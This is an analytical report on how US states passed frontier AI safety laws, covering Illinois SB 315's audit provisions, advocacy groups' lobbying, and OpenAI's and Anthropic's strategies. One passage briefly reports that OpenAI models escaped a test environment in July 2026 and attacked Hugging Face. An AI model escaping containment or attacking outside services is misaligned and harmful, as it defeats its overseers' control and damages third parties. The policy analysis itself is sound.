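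SB 315 led a package of eight bills. The others covered subjects such as data privacy, rent-setting software and ticket bots, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats at the Artificial Intelligence safety and privacy press conference*. One of them, SB 316, would require AI companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. HB 4705's child-protection plans would have covered some of the same ground as SB 316.

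Republican support grew after the rewrite. Senator Sue Rezin became a chief co-sponsor on May 20. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, had criticised the first version in committee, but he and Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader, became chief co-sponsors on May 27. Didech took over the bill in the House, although it lacked the child-protection plan from his own bill. He told The Center Square that SB 315 was nearly the same as the laws in New York and California. The House passed the Senate's text unchanged.

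Pritzker had already promised to sign the bill, as Duball and White reported in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president had failed to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Two of the largest companies the law regulates had supported it.

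### Who asked for the changes

*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) attributes the amendments to requests and recommendations from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The article does not link individual changes to individual parties, so the last column of the table is an inference from each party's interests and public statements. The earlier version comes from Amendment 1, published by the Illinois General Assembly.

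| Provision | Amendment 1, May 11 | Act as signed | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Any third party that follows "best practices" | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Senate Republicans |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may forbid copying and require review on its premises | An AI company |
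| What auditors report | Any noncompliance | Whether the developer has "substantially complied", and any material deviations | An AI company |
| State's access to the audit report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions also for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | An AI company |
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 | An AI company or the agency |
| Registration and fees | None | Yearly ownership statement and a share of the state's costs | The agency |
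| Federal rules that can replace the state's | Need not include audits | Must include equivalent audits | Secure AI Project |

The first row has the best evidence. On May 13, Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. The rewrite filed six days later set qualifications for auditors, and Schweikert reports that the amendments eased some Republicans' concerns.

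The state's reduced access to audit reports is probably the most important concession. HB 4705 would have let the attorney general inspect the unredacted report, and Amendment 1 would have allowed nearly the same access. Under the final act, a developer can withhold trade secrets even from the attorney general, who has to decide whether to sue. But the act's public records section mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so its drafters must have expected the state to receive some.

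The May 19 rewrite also added the registration scheme, which closely resembles New York's, and introduced the undefined terms and broken cross-reference that remain in the act. Amendment 1 has none of these, though it already had New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The drafters apparently added more of New York's law to a largely Californian text in a hurry.

The last two amendments were smaller. According to the Illinois General Assembly, Amendment 3 only deleted a sentence that would have stopped cities from regulating how businesses disclose their use of AI to consumers. Amendment 4, which Edly-Allen filed on the day of the Senate vote, probably removed the two sentences on modified models.

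Those two sentences were relevant to a complaint from Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. He feared that the law would cover small companies that adapt someone else's open-source frontier model. Under the deleted text, the law would have covered a company that modified a model only if the company itself met the definition of a frontier developer. The act still defines a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, but it no longer directly addresses companies that modify models.

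Kudon also called audits an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit. He replied in part that $500 million would seem like less as the industry grew. The act provides no way to raise the threshold, whereas HB 4705 would have let the attorney general update its definitions every year.

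TechNet raised a stronger objection on May 20, when its representative, Ninia Linero, argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards or certifications. The rewrite requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but none yet exist for frontier AI safety. Kudon similarly said that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models. Wisor answered that specialist evaluation firms and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the audits.

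Each side gave something up. The final act lacks the child-protection plan, as well as HB 4705's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk and its requirement that safety plans be good enough to prevent such risk. OpenAI did not get the liability protection it wanted. The act creates no new right to sue, but it preserves existing legal remedies, so victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims. It is stricter than HB 4705 only on the usual deadline for incident reports and the penalty for repeat violations.

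### Where the audit requirement came from

Didech's bills had included yearly audits since HB 3506 in February 2025, and Edly-Allen's SB 3261 included them too. The audits are the main feature of those bills that survived the negotiations. However, Amendment 1 already contained the phrases that SB 315 shares with California's vetoed SB 1047, so someone had added them during the private talks or earlier, perhaps from SB 1047 itself or from the original RAISE bill, which also referred to audit reports.

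OpenAI is unlikely to have proposed the audits, since SB 3444 would only have required developers to explain whether and how they used outside assessors. Anthropic is a more plausible supporter because it had backed SB 3261, which included audits. MultiState notes that advocates had already pushed for audits in California and New York. Edly-Allen herself defended the audit requirement, telling Moore that the state needed "outside reporting rather than reporting from within".

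The idea returned to New York on May 15, two days after the Illinois announcement, when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill on third-party verification of AI developers' compliance, according to Smith Moses (2026).

### How the audit works

A large frontier developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The state does not license or approve auditors. The act does not require a developer to change auditors periodically, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

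The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other sections. Yet a federal rule can replace the Illinois law only if it requires audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment.

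SB 315 requires an audit of a developer's compliance, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the requirement as "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests a direct test of the models. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to delay release if the model scores above a certain threshold. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and followed its own rule, but would not have to decide whether the tests were hard enough or the threshold low enough.

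The auditor's report must also give the reasons for any deviations and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

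The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to have an audit done or breaks its own framework. A critical audit does not in itself lead to a penalty, but the report could provide evidence of a breach.

Published accounts disagree on when the law starts, partly because it has several starting dates. MultiState, for instance, writes that most of it takes effect in 2027 and the audits in 2028, but the duty to publish a safety framework also waits until 2028. These are the dates in the act as published by the Illinois General Assembly:

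| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Ownership statement and fee | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly audit | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later |
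| Public report on incidents | Emergency agency | By January 1, 2029 |

The delay for frameworks matters little in practice because California already requires them from the same companies. The audit requirement is new, and developers must hire an auditor each year from 2028. The act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first results may not be published until well into 2028 or later.

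### What advocates, sponsors and companies contributed

The Illinois record fits parts of all three explanations for the spread of frontier AI laws. The table applies the tests set out earlier.

| Evidence | What happened in Illinois | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Didech proposed audits before any state had a frontier law | Advocates or legislators |
| Timing | OpenAI endorsed SB 315 after California's law was in force | Companies |
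| Wording | SB 315 follows SB 53 but restores audits that California dropped | Companies for the main text, advocates or legislators for the audits |
| Sponsors | Edly-Allen replaced her bill after talks that included companies | Companies |
| Witnesses | The Secure AI Project testified in April and again in May | Advocates |
| Witnesses | OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the negotiated text | Companies |
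| Later amendments | Auditor qualifications answered Curran's objection | Legislators |

The reason for OpenAI's timing is not entirely clear. OpenAI was still backing SB 3444 three months after SB 53 took effect, so having an acceptable law in California was not enough to make it support a copy in Illinois. The weak prospects of SB 3444 may also have influenced its decision.

Advocates probably influenced the audit requirement more than any other part of the law. The Secure AI Project defended audits when opponents said nobody could carry them out, and it helped shape the amendments. Without advocates, Illinois would probably still have passed something like SB 3312, which was already before the Senate and was close to the California law that companies were used to. Audits would have been less likely, although Didech wanted them and Anthropic had accepted them. This assumes the sponsors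 could have produced their February bills without outside help, which is doubtful for HB 4705 because it shares so much wording with bills in other states.

Edly-Allen mattered most when she agreed to abandon SB 3261. If she had insisted on its child-protection plan and release ban, the session would probably have ended without a frontier law, because only a few weeks remained and OpenAI had not supported those terms. She was easier to replace once the negotiators had a text. Cunningham had led the hearings and later became a chief co-sponsor, so he could have carried the bill. But a bill that started from SB 3444 instead of hers would probably have had no audits.

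Illinois could have passed a law without the consent of OpenAI and Anthropic. Democrats have large majorities in both chambers, and legislators passed the audit requirement over the objections of TechNet and the American Innovators Network. But none of the three Senate bills from February left committee, while SB 315 passed almost unanimously within weeks of winning both companies' support. Without that support, Illinois would more likely have passed a bill by a narrower margin or put off the issue until 2027. The failure of the February bills does not prove that companies could have blocked a law, because Senate leaders may have held those bills back once they expected a compromise.

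One successful case is not enough to tell how much each of these influences mattered. Illinois had committed sponsors, an active advocacy group, two cooperative companies and a willing governor at the same time, and there is no public record of who proposed each clause in the decisive talks. Massachusetts may provide a useful comparison. If it enacts the Senate proposal that OpenAI opposes, that would be evidence that a state can pass a frontier AI law without the company's consent.

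## What advocates and legislators say about where the bills came from

Two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, probably supplied the draft behind the frontier AI bills with child-protection plans introduced in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah in early 2026. Both groups had registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah before the bills appeared there, and the Secure AI Project also worked on the Illinois legislation. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores says he wrote the first draft of the state's bill himself, and Governor Kathy Hochul later brought in wording from California's SB 53.

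### The groups and their part in each bill

Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, lists ten staff on its website, with seven in Washington and one each in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston. The Secure AI Project, which Nick Beckstead co-founded and runs, says it develops and advocates policies to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. The table shows what these groups and their allies did on each bill and what kind of record exists of it.

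| Bill | What the groups did | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored it | Official sponsorship |
| New York RAISE Act | Encode says it "helped pass" the act | Group's own claim |
| Illinois SB 315 | The Secure AI Project testified and asked for amendments; Encode says it "helped pass" the act | News reports; group's own claim |
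| Michigan HB 4668 | The Secure AI Project testified in favour | News reports |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Both groups hired lobbyists | Lobbying filings |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Both groups hired lobbyists and campaigned in public | Lobbying filings; news report |
| Utah HB 286 | The Secure AI Project helped shape the bill; both groups hired lobbyists; Encode gave money to the sponsor's campaign | Lobbying and campaign filings; news reports |

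Lobbying and campaign filings are the most reliable of these records because the law requires groups to file them even when they are unflattering. They show when a group began lobbying and how much it spent, but not who wrote a bill. Official sponsorship in California shows that a legislator accepted a group as a partner, but the group's role can range from drafting the text to organising support for it.

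Encode's own list of achievements is weaker evidence. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also claimed success in shaping the California and New York laws, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Encode, OpenAI and Newsom's office may all have contributed, but each has a reason to exaggerate or play down a role.

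Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety nonprofit, co-sponsored only SB 1047. In Encode's (2025) announcement of SB 53's transparency duties, Economic Security California Action's director, Teri Olle, put much of her emphasis on CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Illinois legislators copied the cluster in early 2026, but Olle's group seems to have worked only in California.

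People also carried experience from one bill to the next. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund before he worked on SB 53. Encode's California policy lead had been on the staff of State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills.

### Lobbying in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah

Two AI safety groups had started lobbying in Republican states by January 2026, although MultiState wrote in May that the AI safety community had seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles after California and New York enacted their laws.

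In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm within days of each other in early January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). A Republican introduced LB 1083 on January 15. By mid-March, the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 between them, not counting staff time. In Tennessee, both groups also registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced the bill there, and they seem to have shared a firm again. They also ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which publicised a poll showing support for the bill.

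Andrew Doris, a senior policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, three months before Representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286. The group also hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, around the time Fiefia introduced the bill. Both facts come from the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*.

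TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the Secure AI Project "helped shape" Fiefia's bill, though his announcement did not name the experts who contributed to it. Adam Billen of Encode told the Examiner that his group had worked with policymakers and others in Utah to "help craft smart policy". The announcement in Utah Policy quoted both groups and ended with a paragraph about each, as a joint press release would.

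The wording and timing of the Illinois, Nebraska and Utah bills had already suggested a shared draft. Pluribus News lists those three states and Tennessee as having bills that cover both catastrophic risk and harm to children, which makes it more likely that Tennessee's bill came from the same draft. The Secure AI Project was active in all four states.

Fiefia could also have passed bill text to legislators elsewhere, since he co-chaired a national task force on state AI policy. But this would not explain why the same two groups had hired lobbyists in all three Republican states before the bills came out.

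Encode also gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on January 14, five days before the date on his bill. The donation is unlikely to have bought his sponsorship, though it looks bad. Nebraska's version of the text was public the day after the donation, so the draft must have been nearly finished by then, and Doris had been registered in Utah since October. The donation is better evidence that Encode wanted to help an ally who was running for the state Senate.

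Fiefia's claim that 90% of Utah voters supported his bill relies on a poll from the same groups, which Encode paid for and the Secure AI Project helped commission. According to the announcement, pollsters asked whether developers should have to adopt safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children. A voter could agree with that without supporting HB 286, which sets particular thresholds and penalties. Encode later used the results in mass texts urging Utahns to press their representatives to pass the bill.

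### Michigan in June 2025

The Secure AI Project had worked with a Republican sponsor before. Representative Sarah Lightner introduced Michigan's HB 4668 on June 24, 2025, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025). A House committee held a hearing on the bill the next day. Doris testified, as did Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group.

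According to Nichols (2025), Lightner's own remarks at the hearing were about a companion bill on crimes committed with AI. She gave the example of a scammer who imitates a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. The two advocates explained the frontier bill. When a committee member asked who would police the companies, Doris described the attorney general's powers, according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*.

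Sponsors often leave technical questions to experts, so this does not prove that the advocates wrote HB 4668. But the advocates probably at least helped prepare it, because they had witnesses ready within a day of its introduction and knew its penalties, and Lightner seems to have cared more about the other bill.

### Who pays for the groups

Encode lists several foundations among its funders on its website, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Examiner found grants in tax documents for 2024 of $125,000 from Hopelab, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's network, and $100,000 from Heising-Simons. In 2023, Revanur said the Omidyar Network was the group's main funder.

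The Secure AI Project does not publish a list of donors, but one of them has disclosed his support. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money through a process that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes. The fund's evaluators recommended these amounts for 2025, all for general support:

| Group | Recommended | Of which advanced |
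|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $285,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | $234,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $520,000, more than the final recommendation |

Encode and the Secure AI Project could therefore expect about $1 million from Tallinn that year. Their Nebraska lobbying cost about 5% of that, so even small groups could afford to work in several states at once.

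Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. The rule does not cover investors such as Tallinn, who put money into Anthropic early on. Anthropic has supported several of the stricter state bills. Tallinn's grants were not tied to particular bills, and there is no sign that he had any say in what the bills contained.

### The charge of a coordinated campaign

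The Examiner presents the lobbying in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as a coordinated campaign by groups with ties to the Left. It is right about the coordination, since Encode and the Secure AI Project shared a law firm, commissioned a poll together and promoted very similar bills in the same month.

The evidence for a left-wing campaign is much weaker. It consists mostly of the politics of Encode's donors and the past jobs of both groups' staff, though the Examiner also cites the pronouns on some employees' LinkedIn profiles. The Examiner links the Secure AI Project to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor, because Beckstead and another senior employee used to work for his main philanthropic organisation. It does not identify a grant from him. The articles also quote Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center warning conservatives about liberal money, but he wrote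 that in 2021, long before any of these bills existed.

Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan and had worked with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties. The groups' choice of sponsors supports these statements, since Republicans introduced the Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah bills. But it is not evidence against coordination, because a group of any political leaning would also seek Republican sponsors if it wanted to pass a bill in a Republican state.

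### What the sponsors say

Bores has given the most detailed account of writing a frontier bill. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), he said he wrote a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers, who returned suggested edits. He circulated another version in December, published the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and June. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for almost a decade, so he could plausibly have drafted such a bill without much help.

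Bores wrote his first draft of RAISE at least a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the bill did not begin as a response to the veto, though it soon became one. Bores said he had "focused a lot" on the feedback on SB 1047 and made many changes, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. An unpublished draft of his bill kept SB 1047's safety plans, outside audits and thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, but left out the shutdown requirement, the state board and the public computing cluster.

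Bores was running for Congress on his AI record when he described this history to Tech Brew, so he had a reason to emphasize his own role. But a reporter had seen the draft before he published the bill, and the draft's contents fit his account.

Wiener told the same reporter that he was happy to see SB 1047 inspire other bills, and advised New York's legislators to "buckle up". He has since promoted SB 53 as a good national standard, in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), and predicted that audits might return under California's next governor. He clearly wanted other governments to follow California, but he doesn't mention sending them bill text in any of these remarks.

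On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, used the California law to argue that New York should enact their own bill, RAISE. In December, Hochul sent back a version that replaced their text with language nearly identical to SB 53's, according to people who had seen it and spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The chapter amendment that became law supports their account. Encode can fairly say that it helped pass an act in New York, but SB 53's wording reached the state through the governor's office, after AI companies lobbied.

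Bores also gives the most useful account of the Massachusetts and Illinois bills. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk to an AI safety audience in early June 2025, he went through frontier bills in eight states. He described the Massachusetts bill by Senator Barry Finegold as "basically an exact copy of 1047". This cannot be the version of S 2630 that CSIS found to match SB 53, because SB 53 had no transparency duties at the time. Massachusetts legislators seem to have followed California twice, first with SB 1047 and then with SB 53. Bores warned that he had put his survey together quickly and had probably got a detail or two wrong, but he knew SB 1047 well and is unlikely to have misidentified a near-copy of it.

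Bores also said that Representative Daniel Didech had made a "great push" in Illinois with "help from many people in this room". He meant HB 3506, a February 2025 bill containing wording that appeared in SB 53 months later. Advocates are a plausible source for that wording. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 and testified for Michigan's HB 4668, the bill most similar to HB 3506. If the group or its allies had a draft in early 2025, legislators in all three states could have used it. But Bores did not say who had helped Didech or how, and help with a bill can mean calling other legislators rather than writing the text.

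In her comments on SB 315, Senator Mary Edly-Allen discussed the negotiations in Springfield and her reasons for wanting audits, but did not say who drafted the two bills she filed in February 2026. In his announcement, Fiefia explained why he thought Utah needed a law but not where he got the text, and he did not respond to the Examiner's questions. Sponsors have a reason to keep quiet about outside help, especially when critics might call them a front for whoever provided it.

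### Where legislators exchange texts

Legislators also have their own networks. The largest on AI was the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which had more than 200 members from over 45 states by October 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the think tank that convened it. Senator James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired its steering committee.

The group mainly spread bills like Colorado's, which deal with AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, rather than frontier bills. About 60 legislators signed an open letter, published by IAPP, that called for privacy laws, human oversight and a right to know when AI makes an important decision about a person. They planned to release draft model bills for the 2025 sessions. According to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, the resulting bills required developers to share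 information with the businesses that used their systems, and required those businesses to check for bias and discrimination. EPIC, a privacy group, spoke to the members about the Connecticut and Texas bills and the need to prohibit algorithmic discrimination.

The Future of Privacy Forum presented similar findings to a task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and staff in every state. It found that most state proposals concerned AI in consequential decisions, and that most had provisions on algorithmic discrimination.

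Bores and Monique Priestley, who sponsored Vermont's HB 341, signed the open letter. Wiener, Finegold, Lightner, Didech and Edly-Allen did not. The overlap between signers and sponsors is small, but members could have discussed frontier bills in the working group's closed sessions.

The Future of Privacy Forum stopped supporting the group in February 2025, after critics of state AI laws accused it of promoting the bills. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said it had only been a neutral facilitator. In an earlier report, the Forum described a more active role, saying it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Encode was addressing a friendlier audience when it listed the bills it had helped to pass. Organisations seem to claim more or less influence depending on their audience, so their statements are weak evidence without other records.

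Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has since started a State AI Policy Forum. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, the center says that legislators will choose the topics and that the forum aims at "understanding rather than advocacy". This makes the forum an unlikely channel for model bills.

Advocates met legislators in a different way, by organising a letter to Congress during the fight over the federal moratorium in mid-2025. Encode and several other groups organised the letter, which lawmakers from all 50 states signed, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Its lead signers included a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. The organisers would have known which legislators in either party cared about AI, and could have called them about a bill six months later.

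### Who approached whom

The Secure AI Project says it gets "inbound interest" from elected officials who want to support AI safety legislation, and that public support for such laws probably explains much of that interest. In the Examiner's chronology, lobbyists arrived before the bills, which suggests instead that the groups went looking for sponsors. The dates are consistent with both accounts, because a group invited by a legislator would also have to register before lobbying.

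Some help leaves no public record. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wrote a model bill for Congress before it lost its funding, still offers free and confidential comments on draft legislation. Neither Encode nor the Secure AI Project appears to have published a model state bill, so a legislator who wanted bill text from either group would have had to get it privately.

The bills in Illinois, Nebraska and Utah show that someone had a common text ready to give sponsors, even if every sponsor contacted the advocates first. Advocates probably supplied that text, which is enough to explain how the wording spread. Who contacted whom first matters more for judging what would have happened without the advocates. A legislator who already wanted a frontier bill could have copied SB 53, as Edly-Allen largely did in SB 3312, but one whom the advocates had persuaded might have introduced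 nothing.

Bores is the clearest case of a sponsor who would have acted even without the advocates. Lightner looks more like a sponsor whom advocates recruited, though two reports of one hearing are weak evidence. Fiefia could be either. He had worked at Google and was already active in AI policy, but his bill closely follows a text that was circulating in other states. His correspondence with the Secure AI Project from before October 2025, or the Utah drafting office's file on HB 286, would probably show whether advocates recruited him.

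## What AI companies sought from matching state laws

OpenAI wanted large states to pass nearly identical frontier laws, which Congress could then replace with a national law based on them. Anthropic wanted each state to go further than the last, though it too accepted that a strong enough federal law could replace some state rules. Neither company appears to have started the bills that became law in California, New York and Illinois, but the companies had much more influence over which version of a bill passed. Illinois SB 3444, which began as an OpenAI initiative, failed.

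### OpenAI's first responses to state bills

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would deal with the federal government through a single office and be exempt from state rules (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). State legislators had 741 AI bills pending at the time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that "overly burdensome state laws" would help China.

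OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047 the year before, and Encode's Nathan Calvin told Politico that the company then tried to weaken SB 53. Calvin is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on that bill, but OpenAI's own correspondence supports part of his account.

On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking that California consider a frontier developer compliant with state rules once it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Under this proposal, OpenAI could have met California's requirements with almost no further effort. It already worked with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, and had announced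 a week earlier that it would sign the European code.

SB 53 became law without this general exemption. Six months later, Illinois SB 3444 offered similar routes to liability protection, which makes it more credible that the bill came from OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported the approach because it focused on serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

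In his letter, Lehane also hoped that California would create "a national model for states to follow". OpenAI was therefore interested in matching state laws at least nine months before it explained its strategy to the press. But the model it wanted in August 2025 would have exempted companies like OpenAI from most of what SB 53 now requires.

### The lobbying of Newsom and Hochul

Lehane told Politico in May 2026 that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. He thought Newsom and Kathy Hochul were sensitive to the risk that their states could lose some of the benefits of the AI economy if a law was too strict. His letter to Newsom had made this argument, beginning with the billions of dollars that AI companies add to California's budget and warning that the state could fall behind its competitors.

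Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, called the suggestion that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions "a slap in the face" to the many people who had helped create the laws. Her denial does not rule out that OpenAI had some influence. Between July and September 2025, legislators dropped the audits from SB 53 and narrowed its definition of a safety incident. Both changes suited large developers, but Lehane did not tell Politico which changes, if any, OpenAI had obtained.

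The evidence is stronger for New York. Calvin said OpenAI had weakened the RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) gives the same account of OpenAI's aim, based on a later Politico article. Lehane and Calvin agree on OpenAI's role, although Lehane claims the result as a success and Calvin regrets it. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico's questions.

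OpenAI did not get an exact copy of SB 53 in New York. A company that wanted identical, stable rules had little reason to ask for the New York act's 72-hour reporting deadline or for an office that can require further disclosures, so Hochul and the legislators must have made some choices themselves.

### Reverse federalism

In an interview Politico published on May 20, 2026, Lehane called OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism". The company would get a "critical mass" of large states to pass matching laws, which would amount to a national standard while Congress remained deadlocked. He said the plan followed the tech industry's success with state privacy laws. Privacy advocates regard those laws as giveaways to the industry, but Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because they could help reverse growing public opposition to AI.

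Lehane also said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. By his account, OpenAI did not cause these states to act. This admission is useful because his job gives him a reason to exaggerate the company's influence.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal to Congress dated June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed that federal law take over the main duties in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, including safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and yearly audits. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks.

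The proposal also rejected "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms, two months after OpenAI had backed SB 3444's liability protection. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because that protection had exceptions, but OpenAI had become less insistent on limiting its liability.

Six weeks later, Lehane listed three elements that states should copy: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that adding more could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He described California, New York and Illinois as having aligned on the core elements, though only Illinois requires audits. His list left out whistleblower protection, which OpenAI had included in its federal proposal.

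Lehane also argued that states should leave national security risks and "highly technical reviews" to federal experts. He published this on July 15, the day before the Massachusetts Senate's budget committee added frontier rules to its economic development bill. He did not mention Massachusetts, but the Senate later approved outside evaluations, which are the kind of review he wanted states to avoid.

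Under this plan, OpenAI could use much the same documents and procedures in each state and could oppose stricter bills by pointing to an existing standard. Matching laws would also make a federal law easier to pass, as Lehane wrote, because Congress could adopt requirements that large states had already accepted.

Tokmakov argues instead that dozens of aligned state laws would become a substitute for federal law, and that neither company's strategy would reduce the states' role. He may be right if Congress keeps failing to act. OpenAI's stated aim is different, since both the June proposal and OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* support preemption once a federal framework is in place.

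### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI began asking for more state regulation after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 21, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

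Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for newer ones. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state requirements a year earlier, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. The objection is weak as long as the requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become stronger if legislators extended them to smaller developers, which Kimura thought might happen. He also thought the protections might be necessary, whatever OpenAI's motives.

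On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, covering organisations that assess AI systems, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", which softened his July warning about additions. OpenAI now supported independent audits in Massachusetts too, though not the more frequent evaluations.

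The September endorsements came too late to affect the legislature, which had already passed all four bills. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the same day, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, as the bill's source, so OpenAI's endorsement could lead readers to credit the company wrongly for the bill.

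Lehane's September post has a similar problem, because listing endorsements can make a series of defeats and compromises look like a plan. He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning that it had first lobbied against the bill.

### Anthropic's support for stricter bills

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, four days before the Assembly passed it. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it was better to regulate frontier safety at the federal level, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as technology changed. Tokmakov describes Anthropic as the only major AI company to endorse the bill.

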